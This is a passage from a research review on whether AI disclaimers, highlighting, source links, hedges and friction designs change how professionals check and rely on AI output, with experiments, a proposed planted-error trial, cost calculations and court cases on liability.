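Nobody knows whether professionals use AI output differently once they have been warned, because there seems to be no published trial in which staff used their own AI tool for months, some with a warning and some without. The experiments on general warnings mostly used online participants or, in Kıyak and colleagues' study, medical students. Blanchard and colleagues say field studies of AI tools backed by an organization are rare. The only study they label a field experiment in their table tested training, not a warning.

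Professionals know the subject and have to answer for the result, which should help them catch more errors than online participants do. But deadlines and months of mostly correct answers should make them check less. The earlier results from online participants could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well professionals catch errors at work.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave professionals something related to a warning, such as highlighted errors or training, and from one experiment that recorded how professionals handled wrong answers without a warning.

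### Highlighted errors at Accenture

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment with business research staff at the consulting firm Accenture. The staff had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, a familiar task, and could consult any source. Each received a ChatGPT draft and could use as much of it as they liked.

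One group saw the plain draft. A second saw the draft with likely errors highlighted in orange and a note in blue of anything it had left out from the prompt. A third saw the same markings, plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt or known sources.

MIT Sloan Management Review reports that people with the plain draft found 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% in the second group and 48% in the third. They also missed more errors, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. The second group took no significantly longer than people with the plain draft. The third group, whose draft marked the text that was probably right, took 43% longer on one summary and 61% longer on the other, with no visible benefit from that marking.

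These professionals clearly responded to a warning about a particular sentence, but they may not respond to a general one such as "AI can make mistakes". The highlighting was also better than most companies could manage, because people had helped to prepare it for a tool that didn't exist yet. The article gives no sample size, so the precision of the percentages is unknown.

The highlighting changed people's behavior but not what they said about the tool. All three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for, and highlighting had no significant effect on their trust. By contrast, the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust but did not change people's conclusions. A company that surveyed its staff after introducing such highlighting might wrongly conclude that the highlighting had failed.

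### Training that may have made things worse

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The bottom 5% of performers in the experiment forfeited a form of recognition that counted toward their annual bonus, and the firm told supervisors about the top 20%.

About half the consultants worked on a product launch, which OpenAI's GPT-4 handled well. The rest worked on a business case that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. The case required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), the model processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

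For each task, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training from videos and documents on how to use it effectively. The table shows the results for the business case.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
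| Average score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The trained consultants were the fastest, but they were also wrong most often. Their answers were the most coherent, so a manager reading them would have had little reason to suspect errors.

The evidence that training made accuracy worse is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between the two AI groups is 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 23 and a p-value of about 0.08. Training may have done no harm, but the interval limits any benefit to about one point.

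On the product launch, trained consultants did slightly better than untrained ones, scoring 5.86 out of 10 against 5.68 (p = 0.014). The results on both tasks would make sense if the training led people to use more of the model's output, which helps when the output is right and hurts when it is wrong. The shorter times on the business case also fit this explanation. Companies often combine their warnings with lessons on getting more out of the tool, and these lessons may cancel the effect of the warnings.

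BCG Henderson Institute's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* (2023) makes the most direct claim about warned professionals, reporting that even participants who had been told the tool might give wrong answers "did not challenge its output". This probably doesn't describe everyone, since even among the trained consultants, 60% got the case right. The experiment also did not compare groups that differed only in whether they were warned, so it can't show what effect the warning had.

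GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might well solve the case, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's tools. But the consultants were experts doing familiar work, and they still couldn't tell that the model handled this task badly. That difficulty is likely to persist with newer models.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious errors deliberately added. Medicine is a safety-critical setting, but the trial is useful here because the participants had far more training than most operators will get.

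About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot. Despite 20 hours of training, physicians in the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those in the other group.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the participants had taken it. Untrained physicians might have scored even lower. A company deciding whether to pay for training would need results from a trial with an untrained comparison group.

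### Caseworkers who couldn't judge the chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food benefits and other programs, and had about four years' experience on average. They answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

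None of the caseworkers saw a warning. On questions for which the researchers had prepared a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time, and seeing the wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On the easiest of these questions, which at least three-quarters of people working alone got right, accuracy fell by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right, and a warning would have to change that.

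The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring warnings about the chatbot's limits, but point out that these could also lower trust in accurate suggestions.

Both problems probably arose because caseworkers could not judge how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. From a performance statement such as "right on about eight in ten questions like these", they would have learned something they had not learned from 45 questions. The researchers suggest giving caseworkers an accuracy estimate but haven't tested one.

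The experiment was stricter than real work in that the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. More than a third of the participants failed a demanding attention check, but the researchers kept their answers because people with competing demands on their attention probably better reflect normal working conditions.

### What people report about their own checking

Surveys can cover months of people's own work, but they rely on what people report about it. In 2025, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues published *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information). According to Blanchard and colleagues, the survey linked workers' confidence in generative AI with less critical thinking, and confidence in their own ability to do the task with more. Kelley and colleagues report that the workers described checking output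 against cited or independent sources, but said that barriers such as lack of time limited how critically they could think.

A warning that lowers confidence in the tool might help if that confidence makes people less critical, but the survey can't establish that it does. People may be confident and uncritical because the task is easy and the tool does it well, in which case checking less is sensible. The link with self-confidence is perhaps more useful to a manager, because it suggests that an operator who knows how many orders the crew usually closes is better placed to question the "47" than one who started last week.

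A warning also doesn't give users more time to check AI output. In a January 2026 experiment, HR and finance professionals reviewed a series of five documents with planted errors, according to the design in AEA RCT Registry's *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that 98% of managers in the control group asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it was costly. About half evidently thought another review was worthwhile only if it was free. An operator who has to open the work order list five minutes before a deadline faces a similar choice.

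In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, about 75% of the people who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. In Lockey and Gillespie's article, 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Both figures can be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten belongs in both groups.

People may learn more from being misled by an error than from any disclaimer, but even that has mixed effects. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how chatbot hallucinations had affected their trust. 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported no change may never have noticed a hallucination, and others had been skeptical from the start.

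A few participants first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. One wrote, "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." That is a much stronger reaction than a disclaimer in a footer usually gets, but the survey didn't follow up with participants, so we don't know whether this person later checked more answers.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are the best-known professionals to have been caught using AI output without checking it, even though they are trained to check citations and have had plenty of warning. In June 2023, a New York court penalized lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over citations that ChatGPT had invented. On May 14, 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database of AI hallucinations in legal cases listed 1,434 cases worldwide, according to Blanchard and colleagues.

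The database shows that invented material still reaches the courts despite disclaimers, professional duties and publicity. Blanchard and colleagues infer that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip. That limited inference is reasonable, but the total number of cases can't show that warnings don't work, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

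We can't calculate an error rate from the 1,434 cases, mainly because nobody has counted the filings that people prepared with AI. If there were 100,000 of them, the rate would be 1.4%. If there were 10 million, it would be 0.014%. A growing total could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents now look harder for invented citations.

The count of 1,434 cases is also uncertain. The database can include only cases that somebody noticed and made public, and the total doesn't separate lawyers from people who represent themselves.

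Even an exact error rate for warned lawyers would show the effect of the warnings only when compared with the rate for similar lawyers who hadn't seen any. The database would list the same 1,434 cases even if warnings had prevented nine out of ten invented citations, because it doesn't record the ones that were prevented.

### What two governments learned from their staff

Government teams have published accounts of AI tools that their staff used for months. These accounts are closer to ordinary office work than any of the experiments, but they contain little about checking the tools' output.

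UK Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) describes Assist, a drafting tool that people can use only after completing a course. By May 2025, 70% of all government communicators had completed the training, after changes that raised completion by 180%. More than 30% of users logged in every week, and users' confidence in using AI at work had risen by 23%.

None of these figures measures whether people check what Assist writes. The rise in confidence could mean that communicators know better what to verify, or that they feel less need to. The survey by Lee and colleagues suggests that it matters whether people have become more confident in themselves or in the tool.

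The team does recognize the problem. It warns that AI's greatest risks could come from routine events, such as managers who don't have time to check outputs before using them in major decisions. Because people often overestimate how much time a tool saves them when they self-report, the team's evaluation plan also includes comparing how long tasks take with and without Assist. The team could plant an error in the material for those exercises and count how many communicators catch it, with almost no extra work.

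Thirty staff in a British Columbia government research and records division tried the paid version of ChatGPT after being offered training that covered checking results for accuracy. The Government of British Columbia's *The CITZ Research, Statistics and Records Division takes generative AI to work* reports that the staff didn't find it reliable enough for basic research on unfamiliar topics. They also had mixed success asking it about a document they had just uploaded.

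The staff apparently learned which tasks need care by using the tool for several months and discussing their experiences with each other. But the pilot had no comparison group and relied on what participants reported. Participants estimated that they saved an average of 4.6 hours a week, but it isn't clear whether they subtracted the time they spent checking the tool's output.

The division's advice to other staff is also uneven. Its recommendation to cross-check results against a range of verified sources is sound, but it also suggests asking the assistant how confident it is and what sources it used, which is not an independent check.

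### A trial that would answer the question

A company with a few hundred operators could find out in three months whether a disclaimer changes what they do. It would show "AI can make mistakes" under the chat box to a randomly chosen half of them and no disclaimer to the rest. For each operator, the software would replace ten correct answers with wrong ones, such as a count of 52 closed orders instead of 47. An operator who asks 20 questions a day would get 1,200 answers in 60 working days, so ten planted errors would hardly change how reliable the assistant seems.

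The company would record three things separately:

| | What to record |
|---|---|
| Skepticism | How likely the operator thinks it is that an answer is right, for a small random sample of answers |
| Checking | Whether the operator opened the work order list before using the number, and whether they found the error |
| Reliance | Whether the wrong number went into the report |

*EduPanel* (2026) shows why one measure isn't enough. Experts rated teaching videos and reviewed an AI system's ratings of them, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after correct outputs (17%) as after wrong ones (21%). Judged by revisions alone, they would have looked unable to spot errors.

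The warehouse company could find out where a disclaimer fails by separately recording how skeptical operators are, how often they check answers, and how many wrong numbers they report. If operators become more skeptical but don't check more, the obstacle is probably time or effort. If they check more but still report as many wrong numbers, the checks aren't working, perhaps because operators are asking the assistant to confirm its own answer. The company should also record how operators treat a sample of correct answers, to detect any underreliance.

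The number of operators depends on how large an effect the company wants to detect. Suppose operators accept 40% of planted errors without a disclaimer, which is between the rates that Vicente and Matute and Bo and colleagues found in their unwarned groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, with the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), each group needs

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356

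planted errors. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 0.35 is the average of the two acceptance rates.

This formula assumes that every answer is independent, as if each came from a different operator. Ten answers from one person carry less information, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time. The correction is called the design effect:

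1 + (answers per operator − 1) × correlation between one operator's answers

With ten answers per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The company therefore needs 356 × 2.8, or about 1,000, planted errors per group, which means about 100 operators in each.

Planting more errors per person would only slightly reduce the number of operators needed. With 20 errors each, the company would still need 86 operators per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 40% to 35%, would take about 410 operators per group. Few warehouses have that many, so several sites or companies would have to run the trial together.

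The company would also have to make sure the planted errors did no damage. The software could correct each number after the operator submits the report but before anyone else sees it. Staff should know in advance that the trial includes planted errors, but telling them would warn them more strongly than the disclaimer does. Both groups would get this warning, so the comparison would still be fair, but the disclaimer would probably appear to have less effect than it would in normal use.

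Random assignment is easy to get wrong in a workplace. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested ways of working with Microsoft Copilot among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The control group attended in the morning and the treatment group in the afternoon, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the time of day. Many people in the treatment group also couldn't follow the method as planned, and fewer of them than in the control group produced a document to grade. A warehouse should assign operators at random within each shift and log whether the disclaimer appeared on their screens. If operators share screens, it should randomly assign whole teams instead, which would take more people.

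The three-month trial may also be too short. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) predicts that a general notice has a small effect that fades as users see the assistant being right. That prediction comes from a theoretical model, not data on office staff. The trial could test it by comparing the first month with the third, but each operator would meet only three or four planted errors a month, so with 100 operators per group the trial could detect only a large change.

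## Which ways of stating limits work better than a general warning?

Source links have the best evidence, and telling users where a tool fails has the strongest argument, but neither has beaten a general warning in a direct test. The main evidence comes from five experiments published between 2021 and 2025, none of which included a general warning for comparison. All five used paid online participants. Three used text from a language model, and two used a simulated AI that chose labels or ingredients. Blanchard and colleagues' review covers all five, and none of the four 2026 studies in its table repeats any of them.

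### When is a check worth the time?

An operator can believe a warning completely and still have good reason not to check. A check pays when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the number of minutes an uncaught error costs, and c is the number of minutes a check takes.

As an invented example, suppose 5% of answers are wrong (p), a check catches 80% of errors (d), and an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes (L). A check then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, so if the check takes 4 minutes, the operator is better off not checking. Reading "AI can make mistakes" changes none of these numbers for an operator who already expects one wrong answer in twenty.

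Now suppose the tool's statement of limits also includes an error rate of 20% for answers containing figures. Checking one of these answers takes 4 minutes but saves 9.6 on average. Alternatively, a source link might cut checking time to 1 minute. Checking every answer would then save time overall, even if the operator didn't know which were riskier.

The table compares the two for 100 answers. Four of the 20 answers that contain figures are wrong, as is 1 of the other 80. Each entry is the total minutes lost to checks and uncaught errors.

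| What the operator checks | 4 minutes per check | 1 minute per check (source link) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 300 |
| Every answer | 460 | 160 |
| Only answers with figures | 188 | 128 |

The note about figures saves 112 minutes, the link saves 140, and the two together save 172. An operator with both should still skip checking the 80 answers without figures, because each check saves only 0.6 minutes.

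Whether an operator finds a check worthwhile also depends on who loses the 60 minutes. If a colleague in another department loses 50 of them, an operator who counts only their own time will expect to save 1.6 minutes by checking a figure. That justifies a 1-minute check but not a 4-minute one. Making checks quicker can therefore lead even people who have little to lose from an error to check.

### Do source links make people check?

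Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight trivia questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An assistant suggested an answer to each question. The researchers had prepared its replies with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity and made half of them wrong, but didn't tell participants how many were wrong. Each reply gave the answer alone or with an explanation, three source links, or both.

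The first two rows of the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two rows are calculated from those rates and show how many of 100 final answers would be correct, assuming people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way.

| | Bare answer | Explanation | Source links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
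| Correct answers if Theta is right half the time | 45 | 48 | 53 | 52 |
| Correct answers if Theta is right 90% of the time | 63 | 72 | 69 | 74 |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own.

When Theta gave no explanation, adding links made people agree more with its right answers and less with its wrong ones. The increase for right answers was not statistically significant, but the links' effects on right and wrong answers differed significantly (p = 0.002). Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong.

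If a tool is right nine times in ten, though, explanations help more than links alone, and providing both helps most. Explanations help here only because they lead people to accept more answers, which is useful when most answers are right but doesn't help an operator find the wrong ones.

The experiment also gives rough real values for two terms in the calculation. People spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked a link and 1.08 minutes when they had links but didn't click, so a check took about a minute, as in the invented example.

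But the checks caught far fewer errors than the 80% in that example. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. If the clickers would otherwise have done no better than the rest, clicking prevented only about one in six of the wrong answers they would have given. With d at 0.17, a check saves about half a minute when 5% of answers are wrong, so even a one-minute check takes longer than it saves. The estimate is crude, because people who click may differ from people who don't, but it shows that a quick check isn't worth much if it usually misses the error.

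Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. Some wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 even when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation. The links in the experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. Kim and colleagues warn that tools in actual use sometimes cite sources that don't support the text or don't exist, in which case the links might only make a wrong answer look better.

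A link on the warehouse's "47" should open the list of work orders behind the count and show how the assistant selected them. If the assistant counted orders opened yesterday instead of orders closed yesterday, a bare list of 47 orders would seem to confirm the answer. With the heading "Opened yesterday" above the list, the operator could spot the mistake in seconds. Checking this list would be quicker than following three links to general web pages, and more likely to reveal the error.

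Sometimes the error is visible in the answer itself. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight such contradictions. However, none of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a harmless slip in its explanation.

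### Telling users where the tool fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the equivalent of the note about figures. Each of their 225 participants did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images or identifying birds. The AI was a simulated classifier, which picks a label instead of writing text.

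The researchers told every participant who had the AI's help that it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two problem groups, such as pairs of similar birds. Some participants also saw a note on each problem item giving the AI's accuracy for that type, for instance that it was right only 20% of the time.

People with the AI and the notes did better than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points on the reviews and 0 to 16 points on the birds (95% confidence intervals). But they didn't do significantly better overall than people with the AI and no notes, which is the comparison that matters to a supplier deciding whether to add notes. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. On the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, which left little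 room for the AI or the notes to help.

The notes clearly helped with only one of the six problem groups, two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's label did worse on these than people working alone, and the note prevented this. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they write that such descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance "across three domains".

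In the fake review task, participants had only two choices, genuine or fake, so when a note put the AI's accuracy at 20%, they could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite label. Yet the notes didn't significantly improve accuracy on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A note should therefore include what to do next, for example "Counts for a single day are wrong about one time in five. Use the total at the top of the work order list instead."

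Cabrera and colleagues also recommend keeping such notes short and limiting them to common or serious errors. The notes did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI.

Before writing such a note for a generative assistant, a company has to find out where the assistant fails. The researchers already knew this because they had set the error rates themselves. A warehouse could check 100 answers containing figures against its records, which would take under seven hours at four minutes each. If 20 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 12% and 28%. That range is wide, but even its low end would justify the note, because in the example a four-minute check is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 8.3%.

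### Can an answer carry its own warning?

A note about a type of answer also covers many correct answers, while a hedge (a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but") can apply to a single answer.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in answers to medical questions. Mistakes in medicine can do more harm than in most offices, but the study is useful here because it changed only the wording of the answers. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine. These were lightly edited from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong.

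In one group, half of the AI's replies began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. Their accuracy was higher, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%. But people with no AI scored 74.2% and took less time, so the hedges mostly made up for accuracy lost by using the AI.

Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but". These had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters. They may be right, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two hedged groups (72.8% and 67.9%), so these results aren't a strong reason to prefer "I'm not sure".

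A supplier may also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges such as "I'm not sure". People who saw them were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), though their ratings of its trustworthiness barely changed. One participant found the AI "very non-committal".

The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. This tested the wording fairly, but it would be a bad way to run a real assistant. Among people who saw the first-person hedges, a hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. This raises overall accuracy if half the AI's answers are wrong, but lowers it from about 87% to 85% if nine in ten are right. With the impersonal hedges, the same nine-in-ten calculation gives a fall from 89% to 80%.

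Hedges should appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a language model's expressed confidence matched its accuracy.

Exact wording can strongly affect reliance when people have an easy alternative. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people could use a language model's answer to a trivia question or look up the answer themselves. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52% and "I'm pretty certain it's" got 80%, although most writers would use them interchangeably. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of the gap between those two phrases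 may be chance. A supplier that wants users to understand how confident each hedge is should still pick two or three phrases and use each one consistently.

Highlighting is more precise because it can mark a single number. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business by comparing cargo space with length. In their first experiment, people using a search tool built on a language model took 1.6 minutes, compared with 3.4 for people using an ordinary search engine. But on a question where the tool often gave a wrong measurement, 47% of the people using it chose the right car, compared with 93% of people using ordinary search.

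The second experiment, with 120 people, tested highlighting in a similar tool built on GPT-3. One group saw no highlighting, one saw numbers in red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and one also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the difficult question, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with both colors. Accuracy on the easy questions was about the same in all three groups.

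The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to search again. Among participants who began the difficult question by asking the tool for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 with highlighting searched again, compared with 2 of the 19 without it. This took some extra time. Participants rated the tool slightly lower for reliability and overall experience when it had highlighting, but the differences were not statistically significant.

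However, anyone who asked again would usually get the right numbers, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the difficult question. An assistant at work may instead repeat its mistake, so a highlight should point users to another source as well as to the problem.

They had also set up the study so that the model usually assigned its errors a low probability. A low probability means that the model could easily have written a different number, and Spatharioti and colleagues caution that this doesn't always match how likely the number is to be wrong. In the warehouse example, if the assistant misread the question and retrieved the number of orders opened yesterday, it would copy "47" from the search result with a probability near 100%, and the number would appear without a highlight, or in green.

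Some signals may work better than the model's own probabilities. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of programmers in which highlighting the code people were most likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code the model found least probable. The highlights that helped staff at Accenture also didn't depend on the model alone, whereas the ones Bo and colleagues tested did.

### Making people think before they see the answer

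Some designs make it harder to accept an answer without thinking but give no information about errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, not a language model, suggested replacements and gave reasons.

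One group had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. A second chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. The third waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. The researchers compared these groups with people who immediately saw the suggestion and the reasons for it, and in some cases the AI's confidence when it was uncertain.

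The three designs significantly reduced overreliance, though people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People liked the most effective designs least. On average, the benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, so a company that adds such a design may help its most careful staff more than the staff it is worried about.

Friction also adds time to every answer, including the right ones. An operator who asks 20 questions a day and waits 30 seconds for each will spend about 42 hours a year waiting. With the earlier numbers, an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes and one answer in twenty is wrong, so errors waste an average of 3 minutes per answer. The 30-second wait saves time overall only if it prevents more than one in six of the errors that would otherwise get through. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, it has to prevent more than five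 in six.

That is a reason to save the pause for the answers that matter most, such as the quantity on a large order. People also need something useful to do while they wait. In the nutrition task, they could study the photo, but an operator waiting for yesterday's count has nothing to study unless the work order list is already open. Managers should also be wary of copying the processing message, since the AI in the experiment was simulated and wasn't processing anything. Staff who discovered that the delay in their own tool was fake might reasonably suspect that other things in it were fake too.

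Asking the operator to guess first would be quicker, and an answer far from the guess would stand out. But the operator might still follow wrong advice, as Bo's participants often did even after first answering alone.

### Do unmarked answers look safe?

If an assistant marks some answers as doubtful, people may stop questioning the rest. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, people who got the notes seemed to rely more on the AI for items without one than people who had the AI alone, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. More reliance was a good thing in this case, because the AI was right about 95% of the unmarked items.

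The medical experiment suggests the opposite. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people who had seen "I'm not sure" on other answers were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. The hedges may have reminded them that the AI could be wrong on any answer. But impersonal hedges had no such effect on unmarked answers, and Kim and colleagues made these comparisons only as an exploratory analysis, so the evidence is weak either way.

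If people do become less careful with unmarked answers, they may be right to. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and highlights 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. The error rate among the 85 unmarked answers is about 5%, compared with 10% for all 100. If each check takes four minutes and finds 80% of errors, checking every answer was worthwhile before the highlighting, but now only the 15 marked answers are worth checking.

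| | Check all 100 answers | Check the 15 marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent checking | 400 | 60 |
| Errors that get through (average) | 2 | 5.2 |
| Minutes lost to those errors | 120 | 312 |
| Total minutes lost | 520 | 372 |

The highlighting saves almost two and a half hours, but more than twice as many errors get through. A manager might accept that for internal reports, where each error wastes about an hour. In figures that go to customers, a single error could do far more damage, so staff should check those figures whether or not the assistant has marked them.

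## Does a disclaimer move responsibility to the user?

A disclaimer can help a company in court, but it doesn't reliably move responsibility to the user. In the main rulings so far, judges have also considered what the user already knew and how easily the company could have prevented the error. Most of these cases concern customers or members of the public, so they only partly settle who pays when an operator relies on a wrong answer at work.

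### One warning, two purposes

In May 2023, a line under the text box warned users that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to a court filing available from Law360. To limit its own liability, OpenAI also required users, in its terms of use, to "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published". The warning gives users a rough idea of what to doubt, but the terms are more useful to a judge who may later have to decide whose job it was to check the output.

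A short line such as "Check important information" can serve both to limit liability and to guide users, but in longer texts the two purposes require different wording. To limit liability, a lawyer needs wording that covers every possible error, including errors nobody has thought of, and a record that the user accepted it. A designer trying to guide users needs to name the few most likely errors and show them next to the answer. Pricefx's list of almost every possible fault makes more sense as a way to limit liability than as guidance.

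Lawyers may also worry that a specific warning will look like an admission. Suppose the supplier of the warehouse assistant writes that counts for a single day are wrong one time in five. A customer who loses money could cite that sentence as evidence that the supplier knew about the fault and sold the tool anyway. The supplier could answer that it had warned the customer about exactly this error. Both arguments have some support in the rulings.

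### An airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, that Air Canada didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

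Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

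Blanchard and colleagues cite the case to argue that disclosing the risk of errors gives an organization only limited protection, but the decision doesn't mention such a disclosure. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers didn't decide whether those terms would have protected it. A clear warning beside the chatbot's answer might have mattered, because Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

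### A false accusation

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, warnings counted in the company's favor. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely said the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from the foundation. ABA Journal reports that Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that this was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

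Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, gives three independent reasons why OpenAI won, and only the first involves warnings. A statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact, and Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. According to the order, which Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses" and had received repeated disclaimers.

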